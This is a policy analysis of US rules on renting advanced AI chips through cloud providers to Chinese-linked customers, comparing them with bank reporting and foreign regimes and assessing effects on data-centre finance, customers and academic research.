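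The suspension doesn't weaken the November rule's headquarters test, but that rule and the 50 per cent rule cover different companies. The 50 per cent rule would cover a joint venture run from Singapore in which two listed Chinese companies hold 30 per cent and 25 per cent. The November rule might not, because the venture may have no Chinese ultimate parent. Both rules depend on tracing owners, the part of a customer check that a provider is most likely to get wrong.

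### Do officials use the reports they get?

A mandatory report is useful only if somebody acts on it. Bank reporting is the closest precedent. American banks must report large cash transactions and, usually within 30 days, transactions they suspect involve crime. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes them available to investigators.

FinCEN received about 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.5 million cash reports in the 2024 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. Together they had spent $2.4 billion on financial-crime compliance in a year, employed 14,000 people for it and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of those reports.

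That 4 per cent understates how much officials use the reports, because an investigator can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN has said that about 16 per cent of the FBI's active investigations had a direct link to a bank report. The main suspect had a related report in more than 80 per cent of the cases that the tax agency's criminal branch recommended for prosecution. Those figures don't show that the reports were decisive, because millions are on file and many suspects will have one anyway. The record for cash reports is worse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement had looked at only about 5 per cent of those filed over a decade.

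Bank reports therefore seem most useful as an archive where an investigator who already has a name can find accounts, partners and dates. BIS could use cloud reports the same way. If it had had a register of large rentals when it became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, it could have checked within minutes who was using the company's chips, assuming the entries were true.

A requirement to report only very large training runs could produce far fewer reports. For the 2024 proposal, Commerce estimated 500 notifications a year at 20 hours each, or the work of about five full-time staff. Reporting every new foreign account could mean 1.8 million reports a year, by Commerce's high estimate. At 20 hours each, those would take about 18,000 full-time staff, some thirty times as many people as work at BIS.

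Banks report suspected crimes, but most of the rentals a cloud provider would report are legal. For example, a Chinese company can rent 10,000 H200s in Virginia without breaking any export rule, so an official who reads about the rental may have nothing to enforce. The report could still help the government estimate China's computing power or decide whether to change the law.

Timing also matters more for reports on computing than for bank reports. A bank report that arrives a month late can still help prosecutors seize a house, but a report on a training run that arrives after the customer has downloaded the model is too late for anyone to recover it.

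Two banks usually handle each money transfer, so investigators can compare the sender's bank's report with the recipient's bank's report. For a cloud rental, they often have only one provider's records. The chip maker's sales records can confirm that the chips exist, but they don't show who used them.

Banks are legally protected from lawsuits by customers they report, while cloud providers are not, and banks must not tell customers about the reports. Examiners check whether banks are reporting properly, and the penalties for failure can be severe. TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the country, pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored. The government took years to stop this, despite regular examinations and half a century of practice. BIS has no comparable corps of examiners for cloud providers, and the 2024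 proposal would have relied largely on the providers' own annual certifications.

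## Rules in other countries that host or rent the capacity

BIS often has only one provider's records for a rental, so reports collected by other countries in the chain would help. None of the places in the table appears to have published a rule requiring cloud providers to routinely report their foreign AI customers, though each has closely related rules.

| Place | Closest rule | What officials learn from it |
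|---|---|---|
| China | Registration of AI technology exports, since October 2026 | Who abroad receives Chinese technology |
| Japan | Licences for exporting goods and technology | Nothing about a customer who rents bare chips |
| Malaysia | Permit and advance notice before American AI chips leave the country, since July 2025 | Where the chips are going |
| Singapore | Permits for strategic goods | Where the goods are going |
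| European Union | Notice from developers of very large AI models | Who developed a model offered in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Export licences, and incident reports from cloud companies | Nothing routine about customers |

### China: registering technology that leaves the country

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that, under the catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export anything else freely but must register the contract.

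Computing clusters and chips appear only among the restricted technologies, according to the journalist Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The draft would also restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations of computing;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

The first figure matches the interim threshold for the American training report, but the Chinese duty falls on whoever sends the technology abroad rather than whoever rented out the chips.

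The draft applies when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API does not, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also doesn't count access through websites, apps or hosted software as an export. A French company that rents chips in Shanghai probably wouldn't appear in an export filing, because it receives the results of its own computing, not the technology behind the cluster. The Shanghai provider would normally still check the company's identity, since China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for many network services.

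The draft is more relevant to Chinese companies that compute abroad. If the Beijing parent in the earlier example sent an unpublished model with 2.5 trillion parameters to its Singapore subsidiary to run on rented H200s in Malaysia, the parent would seem to need a Chinese export licence under the draft.

The licence would be automatic if the company used its own cloud abroad, according to the ministry's answers in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It would also be automatic for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad. The ministry gave a company's own overseas cloud as one example of a lower-risk case, so rented machines might qualify too, but it didn't mention them. American rules instead favour renting, since they are stricter about selling chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad than about renting them to it.

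The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Meanwhile, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement, and this duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control while holding the technology;
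- receives a specific instruction from the ministry to register.

The exporter gives basic details about itself and the recipient, along with the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. Rong traces much of the policy to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. Registration would give them earlier notice of a similar deal.

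By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the system to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing could learn from the registrations about some of the overseas projects that BIS is trying to find. However, the main details listed in the announcement don't include the number of chips or the cloud provider's name. Technology that is already public is exempt, so a company can run a published Chinese model in Malaysia without registering it.

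### Japan: processing power is neither goods nor technology

A data centre in Tokyo can in principle rent AI chips to a foreign company without a licence under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-compliance services, reaches this conclusion by going through the law's categories:

- "Goods" means movable property, and the servers don't move.
- "Technology" means specific information needed to design, make or use goods, and processing power isn't information.
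- The law also controls a few services, but these are mineral processing, nuclear fuel reprocessing and radioactive waste treatment.
- A provision on electronic transmission covers controlled technology sent out of Japan, whereas the renter sends in its own data and gets results back.

Japan is stricter than the United States about software on rented machines. Under a circular from its economy ministry, letting a foreigner use a controlled program on a server counts as providing that program, even if the foreigner can't download it. BIS reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. A Japanese provider may therefore need a licence for a program it has preinstalled on a cluster, but not for the cluster itself. Teaching the customer to tune the machines can count as technical assistance.

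Under the circular, a contract can count as a technology transaction if the provider signs it knowing that it can see the customer's controlled technology. This gives Japanese providers a reason to avoid having access to customers' files, which could make it harder for them to monitor customers more closely.

Hamamoto admits that his argument rests on what the law leaves out. He found no official Japanese statement like BIS's 2009 letter, and no mention of remote access in the 2024 interim report of the ministry's export control panel. A provider with an unusual contract would therefore be wise to ask the ministry. In January 2026, a separate government panel recommended protecting large volumes of data in data centres and clouds from foreign interference, but warned against unduly hindering data-centre construction. The government left this proposal out of its June 2026 legislation. Even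 if revived, the proposal concerns data protection and would not require providers to name foreign customers.

The Japanese reseller in the earlier example therefore seems to have no duty to report to the Japanese government on the Singapore company. It may still need a US government licence for the same contract because the chips are American.

### Malaysia and Singapore: controls at the port

Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that companies need a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers items not on Malaysia's control list. A company must give at least 30 days' notice if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse such an item, which gives exporters a reason to ask who the buyer is.

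These duties apply only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, so they don't cover a data centre in Johor that imports a thousand H200s and keeps them there, even if all its users are in Shenzhen. Malaysia has licensed cloud companies under its communications law since 2022, so officials can identify many providers, but the licence does not appear to require providers to list their foreign customers.

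Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, goods in transit, brokering and electronic transfers of controlled technology. Renting out processing power doesn't clearly fit any of these. The Singapore company in the example never handles a chip, so a permit system for goods probably wouldn't cover it. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover major cloud and data-centre companies, but the reports it requires are about cyber incidents.

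Both countries have some reason to go further, given the licence requirements and threats in BIS's November 2026 rule. The easiest new rule for them might be to require data centres to keep a list of large tenants and their ultimate parents. The list would be useful even if Singapore still refused to enforce American controls, because its own police had trouble tracing servers in the Megaspeed case.

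### The European Union and Britain

The EU's dual-use regulation controls goods, software and technology, including software and technology sent electronically. A cloud company in Frankfurt that rents out H200s normally exports none of these to the customer.

The EU requires developers, not cloud providers, to report large AI models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of knowing that it will. The act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American interim threshold. The duty applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, wherever it trains them. The Singapore company would have to notify the Commission if it trained its model of 2 × 10^26 operations in Malaysia and sold access in Paris, but not if it trained the same model in Frankfurt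 and offered it only in China.

Sanctions are a partial exception to Europe's hands-off approach to renting computing capacity. In October 2025, the EU banned its companies from providing certain high-performance computing and AI services to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. European providers therefore have to identify Russian customers well enough to refuse them. The ban doesn't require routine reports on other customers, but it shows that the EU can restrict computing services without classifying them as exports.

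Britain also focuses its export controls on goods, software and technology, and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its network security rules require cloud companies to register with a regulator and report serious disruptions. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends similar duties to data centres of at least one megawatt. A cluster at the American November threshold needs about that much power. In the EU, data centres of 500 kilowatts or more already have to report their energy use each year. Such records could help officials locate large clusters, but not identify the people using them.

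Neither the European Commission nor the British government appears to have proposed a reporting requirement like the one the United States proposed in 2024. The Commission's 2025 plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and their stated aims did not include reporting on customers.

### How governments might share reports

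No published agreement commits governments to exchange routine reports on cloud AI customers. Governments could share some of this information through several existing arrangements, but all of them would need changes.

| Arrangement | What it does now | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement (42 countries) | Agrees lists of sensitive goods and exchanges information on some exports and licence refusals | Agreement from every member to cover computing services |
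| Export Enforcement Five (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, United States) | Helps members cooperate on export enforcement | Laws in each country that require the reports |
| US–Malaysia treaty on legal assistance | Provides evidence for criminal cases | A criminal investigation, and probably conduct that is also a crime in Malaysia |
| US–UAE arrangement on AI data centres | Provides for checks on who uses the computing power | A duty to send the results to Washington |

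The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international grouping for export controls on dual-use goods, but it is a poor fit. It decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions, and its members do not include China, Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE. Its control on computers also relies on adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. Nvidia's B300 is much faster than the H200 at AI work but more than 20 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic, so it rates lower on Wassenaar's measure.

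The Five Eyes countries could share reports more easily because they already trust each other with intelligence. However, the reports would mostly cover data centres in friendly countries, while many of the rentals that worry the US government are in Southeast Asia.

Legal assistance treaties work case by case. An American prosecutor could ask Malaysia for a data centre's contracts, but Malaysia may be able to refuse if renting chips to a Beijing company is not a crime there. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that includes cooperation on export controls. The agreement did not take effect on signing, and cooperation on controlled goods does not necessarily include handing over customer lists.

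Governments would probably need a new agreement for routine sharing, and they could model it on the one for bank accounts. More than a hundred tax authorities exchange data on foreigners' accounts every year under a common standard. Each country makes its own banks collect the data in the same format, then sends it to the account holder's home country. The home country has good reason to take part because the data helps it collect more tax.

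That incentive would be missing for computing. The United States would want Malaysia to report a Chinese company to it, not to China, and Malaysia would get little in return unless the United States offered something like easier chip licences. Egan and Heim recommended in 2023 that the United States work with other countries on matching customer checks. Those checks would have to be in place before any exchange of information.

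The governments would also have to agree on what counts as a large rental and how to identify the customer. Many companies already have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms use worldwide, and the public record for each code can include the company's ultimate parent. If every provider recorded that code, officials could add up one company's rentals across countries. Each country would still need to check ownership, since a shell company may not declare its real parent.

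American law leaves room to send information abroad, since the Commerce Secretary can release confidential export-control information when it is in the national interest. Getting information from Europe might be harder, because the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when that would conflict with EU or member-state law. An agreement between governments would give cloud companies a firmer legal basis for sharing data than a direct American demand.

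China would probably resist requests from foreign cloud regulators for information about Chinese companies. On 19 August 2026, China's justice ministry declared that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities by making cross-border inquiries about the retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen Business Development Promotion Centre's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). That case concerned foreign subsidies, but Beijing could make the same objection if a cloud regulator asked a Chinese parent company for its ownership files.

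## Effects on cross-border business and research

The 2024 proposal never took effect, so nobody can measure what it did to business or science. As of 5 December, the November 2026 rule had been in force for 16 days. Banks and investors have already reacted, but mostly to what they expect the rule to do, so many of the figures quoted are forecasts.

### Loans and projects since 16 November

The clearest reaction has come from lenders. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The loans are for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

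In Brazil, banks are reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for ByteDance's data centre in the state of Ceará because the chips now need a licence, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026). Construction continues. A week before the rule, ByteDance was considering a second phase at the site and looking for developers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

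The exemption for recommender systems removes the licence requirement for renting out computing power, but even if TikTok's video feed qualifies, shipping the chips to Brazil for ByteDance would still require a licence. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok*, also reported that a US exception did not guarantee chips for the site.

Shares in Malaysian data-centre companies also fell. MN Holdings dropped by as much as 19.35 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. That was the low point of one day's trading, so it is weak evidence of the lasting effect.

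There was also other bad news that month. On 13 November, three days before BIS made the rule public, Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quoted banking executives who said about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. But Malaysia was already expecting new American controls, so anticipation of the rule may have caused some of this earlier damage. Comparing prices just before and just after 16 November can't separate the rule's effect from that of the other news.

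Investment had slowed even earlier. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first half of 2026 (Xinhua, *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring*, 2026), and the total had reached RM123.5 billion by the end of September (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). That leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, 42 per cent below the average of the previous two quarters. A few very large projects can change such figures a lot, but if approvals are low in early 2027, the rule may not be the main reason.

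In November, President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad, though the details are not final. According to Xinhua, the Malaysian research house Kenanga Research estimates that about 36 per cent of large American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move to the United States, which could affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's data centre pipeline. If the plan goes ahead, Malaysian data centres that lose Chinese tenants under the chip rule will find it harder to replace them with American ones.

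### How much business depends on Chinese tenants

Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users, so there is no good public data on how much of the industry's business is at risk. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. She puts the share above 45 per cent for Malaysia and Thailand. Not all of this capacity consists of advanced AI chips, and some of it may run recommender systems, so the share that needs a licence is probably smaller.

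An anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project gave the most pessimistic forecast. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity contracted for future use in South-East Asia "may not happen". He also said that operators had signed large electricity deals early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. Some of those projects might have failed anyway if demand had fallen short.

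Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, was less pessimistic. He said investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with many Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also identified those projects as the most exposed, in an industry that already faced questions about its financing and returns.

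Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were operating in November, according to a report linked in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The rule could therefore do most of its damage by preventing the rest from opening, which will take longer to notice than a fall in share prices.

The losses would also reach data-centre operators, their lenders and their investors. According to Garcia Herrero, independent operators, which lease space to others, run 84 per cent of South-East Asian data centres and fund them mostly with bank loans. South-East Asian banks supplied 31 per cent of the region's syndicated data-centre loans, European banks 19 per cent and Chinese banks 12 per cent. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four, so a rule aimed at Chinese companies could cost American investors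 money.

Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and licence approvals for Chinese tenants. Rental prices will be hard to interpret because they could fall if Chinese customers leave or rise if fewer chips arrive, and the two effects could offset each other.

### How governments have responded

Malaysia's trade minister told the country's data centres on 18 November to comply with the rule, which had not yet taken effect, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States, which was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

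After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Tan reports, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data centre not to host them, lease space to them or provide them with services. This advice goes further than American law, because the Entity List doesn't by itself stop a Malaysian company from renting them an office or a server rack. Few operators that depend on American chips will want to ignore the advice, even though it isn't law.

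The same episode shows how easily officials can get a company's details wrong. BIS listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, but one of them, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the firm was neither a Malaysian company nor a data-centre tenant in the country.

Brazil's government said on 17 November that it was assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazilian companies have a particular complaint because they need the new country licence and their American competitors in Brazil don't. Queiroz points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) that BIS named no Brazilian company involved in diversion. Brazil has been offering incentives to attract data centres, and the rule gives American companies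 a better chance of using those incentives.

China objected most strongly. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Neither ministry named a countermeasure. Global Times and Xinhua are state media, so they are reliable on Beijing's position but weak evidence of what the rule does. Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks before the trade truce ends on 10 January, because China could restrict exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

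### What the checks cost companies

BIS didn't ask for comments before the November rule took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip that step. Companies therefore had no formal chance to give BIS their cost estimates in advance. Commerce's estimates for the 2024 proposal are of limited use because that proposal covered every foreign account but required less work on each.

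Banks offer a rough guide to the cost of checking companies. In a 2016 Thomson Reuters survey, financial firms reported spending an average of $60 million a year on customer checks. They said approving a new corporate customer took 24 days, while the customers said it took 32. Thomson Reuters sold identity-checking services at the time, so it had a reason to make the burden look large.

Whether a cloud provider will investigate a customer's owners depends more on the size of the rental than on the cost of the check. Suppose the investigation costs $20,000 and an H200 rents for $2.50 an hour. A customer renting 800 chips for a year would pay about $17.5 million, so the check would cost about 0.1% of that. But if a customer wanted eight chips for a week, the rental would bring in only $3,360, and a sensible provider would use a cheap automated check or turn the customer away rather than spend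 $20,000.

This is a good argument for a high threshold. It also suggests that a small GPU cloud with a few big customers could afford careful checks, while one with thousands of small accounts could not. Large American clouds have small accounts too, but they can spread the cost of software and lawyers over far more revenue.

Resellers have to ask customers who owns them and pass some of the answers to their own supplier, which may want to sell to the same customers directly. Under the 2024 proposal, for example, a foreign reseller's report on a training run would go first to the American provider and include the customer's name and the size of the job.

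Some checks existed before the November rule. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer, according to Teoh. But a partner can obey that limit and still need a licence. In a data centre with 2,000 H200s, 49 per cent is 980 chips, and 758 are enough to exceed the November threshold.

Providers will also have to change their contracts so that customers must disclose their ultimate parent, report changes of ownership and accept that the service may stop if BIS refuses a licence. Faisal reports that banks now want export-control clauses before they lend. An investment banker told Teoh that once the United States opens an investigation, "no lender will touch you". Losing lenders could do more damage to a data centre built on borrowed money than the fine would.

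Providers may also put Chinese customers on separate machines to prove how much computing power those customers get, but this wastes capacity. If a provider sets aside 757 H200s and a fifth of them sit idle, it loses about $3.3 million a year at the same price, unless it gives up the separation and lets other customers use them.

American companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not need the new country licence, but they must still report their shipments every month. The reports list the equipment, its processing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to the deal, according to Queiroz. A company with an orderly inventory should find this fairly easy, and it costs less than keeping a finished building empty while waiting for a licence.

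### Would customers leave American clouds and chips?

Opponents of these rules often argue that they will drive customers to foreign competitors. The argument works quite differently for the two rules.

A customer could avoid the 2024 proposal by moving to a foreign cloud that owns its machines. That wouldn't work for a large Chinese customer under the November rule, which applies to American chips in any foreign data centre. Such a customer could avoid the rule only by renting chips that American export law doesn't cover or by renting in the United States. In the five newly licensed countries, the rule helps American clouds, because their foreign competitors need licences and they don't.

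The argument about chips therefore matters more now. Its best-known supporter, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He has an interest in selling more chips, but the fall is evidence that Chinese customers switch suppliers when they can't buy American chips. It doesn't show that the replacements were as good or as plentiful.

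The reply is that Chinese chipmakers can't yet fill the gap. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100, according to Garcia Herrero. At that level, a customer would need roughly two to four of them to replace one H100. Both chips also compete with phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

The Institute for Progress, which has argued for tight chip controls, estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The think tank also estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will equal roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100s, measured by total processing performance (TPP). At that rate, Huawei would need about three to seven years to replace the remote capacity, even if it supplied no other customers.

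That makes a quick move to Chinese chips unlikely, but Huawei won't stay at its 2026 rate. Every Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips becomes a more reliable customer for Huawei, which makes new factories easier to finance. The rule could therefore work well for two or three years and still strengthen a competitor over ten.

Export rules may have similarly driven foreign buyers away from American satellites. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its rules for weapons exports, and the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space later sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts. American manufacturers lost market share, but economists can't say how much of that loss was due to the rules, because demand also collapsed after the dot-com boom.

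The best precedent for how customers with no Chinese connection might react is Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance in 2013. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, predicted that American cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, one in ten foreign respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. Yet Amazon's cloud revenue grew from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016.

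Amazon's growth is a good reason to be sceptical of surveys in which customers threaten to leave, although the company might have grown even faster without the disclosures. Moving to another cloud is expensive, and foreign companies that accepted the risk of American surveillance will probably accept an identity check.

### Ordinary foreign customers

For a furniture company in Milan, the problem with reporting would be the paperwork, since it has no reason to fear what BIS would learn. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have to disclose its owners, its means of payment and the places from which its staff log in. Commerce believed that many providers already collected this information, but the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote while the proposal was pending that this might be "a pious hope". The firm also expected the rule to take effect that year largely unchanged, which did not happen.

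Gilbert + Tobin point out that existing customers would also risk losing access, because providers would have to set a date for disconnecting anyone who didn't supply the details. Providers could also share threat information with each other, possibly including a list of high-risk foreign customers. Sharing this information might help them catch a hacker who moves between clouds, but it might equally leave an innocent company with a common name unable to open an account anywhere, without knowing why.

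Providers might decide that some customers aren't worth the cost of checking. A hobbyist in Nairobi who pays $5 a month would take nearly eight months to cover the $39 that Commerce allowed for each check, before any other costs. If the provider also considers Kenya risky, it could avoid both the expense and the risk by refusing all new Kenyan accounts.

Banks have done this, a practice they call de-risking. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that 80 per cent of banks near the US–Mexico border had closed accounts over three years because of money-laundering risk. About the same share had limited or refused accounts for types of customers that draw extra regulatory scrutiny. Some of those customers were surely criminals, but the banks weren't required to determine which ones.

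The same thing happened between countries. The number of active correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of foreign banks, fell by about 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, according to researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. The banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. The total value of payments rose, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have missed the decline.

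The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 is an even closer comparison, because it required foreign banks to identify American account holders and send their details to the US tax authorities. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that some banks responded by refusing American customers. Most of the people they refused owed no tax and had hidden nothing.

Technology companies have also restricted broad groups of foreign users. In 2019 GitHub, which hosts software projects, restricted developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea, many of them students and hobbyists, because of American sanctions. It restored full service to Iran in 2021 after getting a licence. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. No law required this, and Anthropic gave security reasons, so its decision isn't evidence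 that paperwork alone would lead a provider to do the same.

Export controls seem to make suppliers cautious in a similar way. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere found that after the United States restricted exports to particular Chinese companies, American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't target. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value.

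Under the November rule, this caution is most likely to hurt companies whose ownership is legal but complicated. A provider with a waiting list for its chips has little reason to investigate a Singapore company's Chinese shareholder when it can choose a customer from Osaka instead. The effect will be hard to measure because companies that receive no quotation rarely learn why.

Large customers are better protected, since a provider that earns $17.5 million a year from one account will accept a lot of paperwork to keep it. But large customers also have more to lose from disclosure. A provider that asks what a cluster is for may learn about a customer's unreleased product, and many cloud providers also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. A rule could reduce this risk by letting customers send sensitive details directly to the government, but neither rule's reporting chain currently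 allows this.

### How academic computing compares with the thresholds

Most academic research uses far too little computing to reach any of the thresholds. In a 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions, Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics typically had one to eight GPUs at a time, for days or weeks. Most had no budget for renting cloud computing. The sample was small and the researchers volunteered, but even a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

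The table compares that typical maximum with some larger academic machines. The third column gives each machine's computing power as a share of 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November rule.

| User or machine | GPUs | Share of the November threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic project, at most | 8 H100s | 1% |
| Princeton University's AI cluster, as announced in 2024 | 300 H100s | 40% |
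| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore's national supercomputer | 320 H100s | 42% |
| Isambard-AI, a British national computer in Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | 7 times |
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | about 24,000 GH200s | 32 times |

(A GH200 combines a processor with a GPU that has the same peak speed as an H100.)

Eight H100s would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, even in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. JUPITER could perform them in about two months but would not meet the interim test for the 2024 training report, because its theoretical maximum speed is about half what the test required.

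The two national machines above the November threshold don't automatically need a licence either. The threshold applies to computing power provided to organisations from the listed countries, so Chinese partners would have to receive about 14 per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity, or 3 per cent of JUPITER's, before a licence could be required. The research for an ordinary joint paper uses far less.

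### Researchers the rules could still affect

The licence requirement applies to laboratories in the five newly licensed countries however small their projects are. A Thai university that wants to buy one server with eight H200s faces the same requirement as a company that wants a thousand. Queiroz notes that the country requirement does not distinguish between private investors and public institutions.

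Brazil's planned national supercomputer is the most important example so far. The science ministry and its National Laboratory for Scientific Computing plan to spend about R$1 billion on AI computing, and the machine may need thousands of advanced chips. BIS didn't mention the project, and nobody has reported a refusal. But the laboratory could choose a supplier and secure the money, then still have to wait for a decision from the US government. Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+ already has its chips, so this problem would arise only when its operators expand the system or replace the chips.

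A laboratory that can't wait could rent from an American cloud company in São Paulo or Singapore, which can receive chips without the country licence. Renting would keep the research going, but it would also make the laboratory more dependent on foreign companies, which Brazil's project is meant to avoid.

The November rule is less clear about Chinese researchers. It doesn't treat a Chinese student at a German university as a Chinese company, but it might cover a Chinese university, because BIS refers in some places to "companies" and in others to "an entity". Tsinghua University, for example, is clearly an entity with its headquarters in Beijing. BIS could settle this with one sentence in the final rule, and universities have until 19 January to ask for it.

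The rule also complicates sponsored research because it covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" it. Queiroz warns that it could reach an apparently independent organisation that develops models for a restricted company. If Alibaba paid a Malaysian university to train a model on 1,000 rented H200s, the cloud provider might need a licence even though its customer was a Malaysian public institution. The provider would have to ask who was funding the work, because an ownership check wouldn't show this.

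Shared national computers could face this more often than individual laboratories, since they serve hundreds of projects at once. Researchers must apply for time, so operators usually know each project's leader and institution, but they may not know every co-author's employer or who will use the finished model. A cautious operator might exclude projects with Chinese partners, although nearly all of those projects would be far below the threshold.

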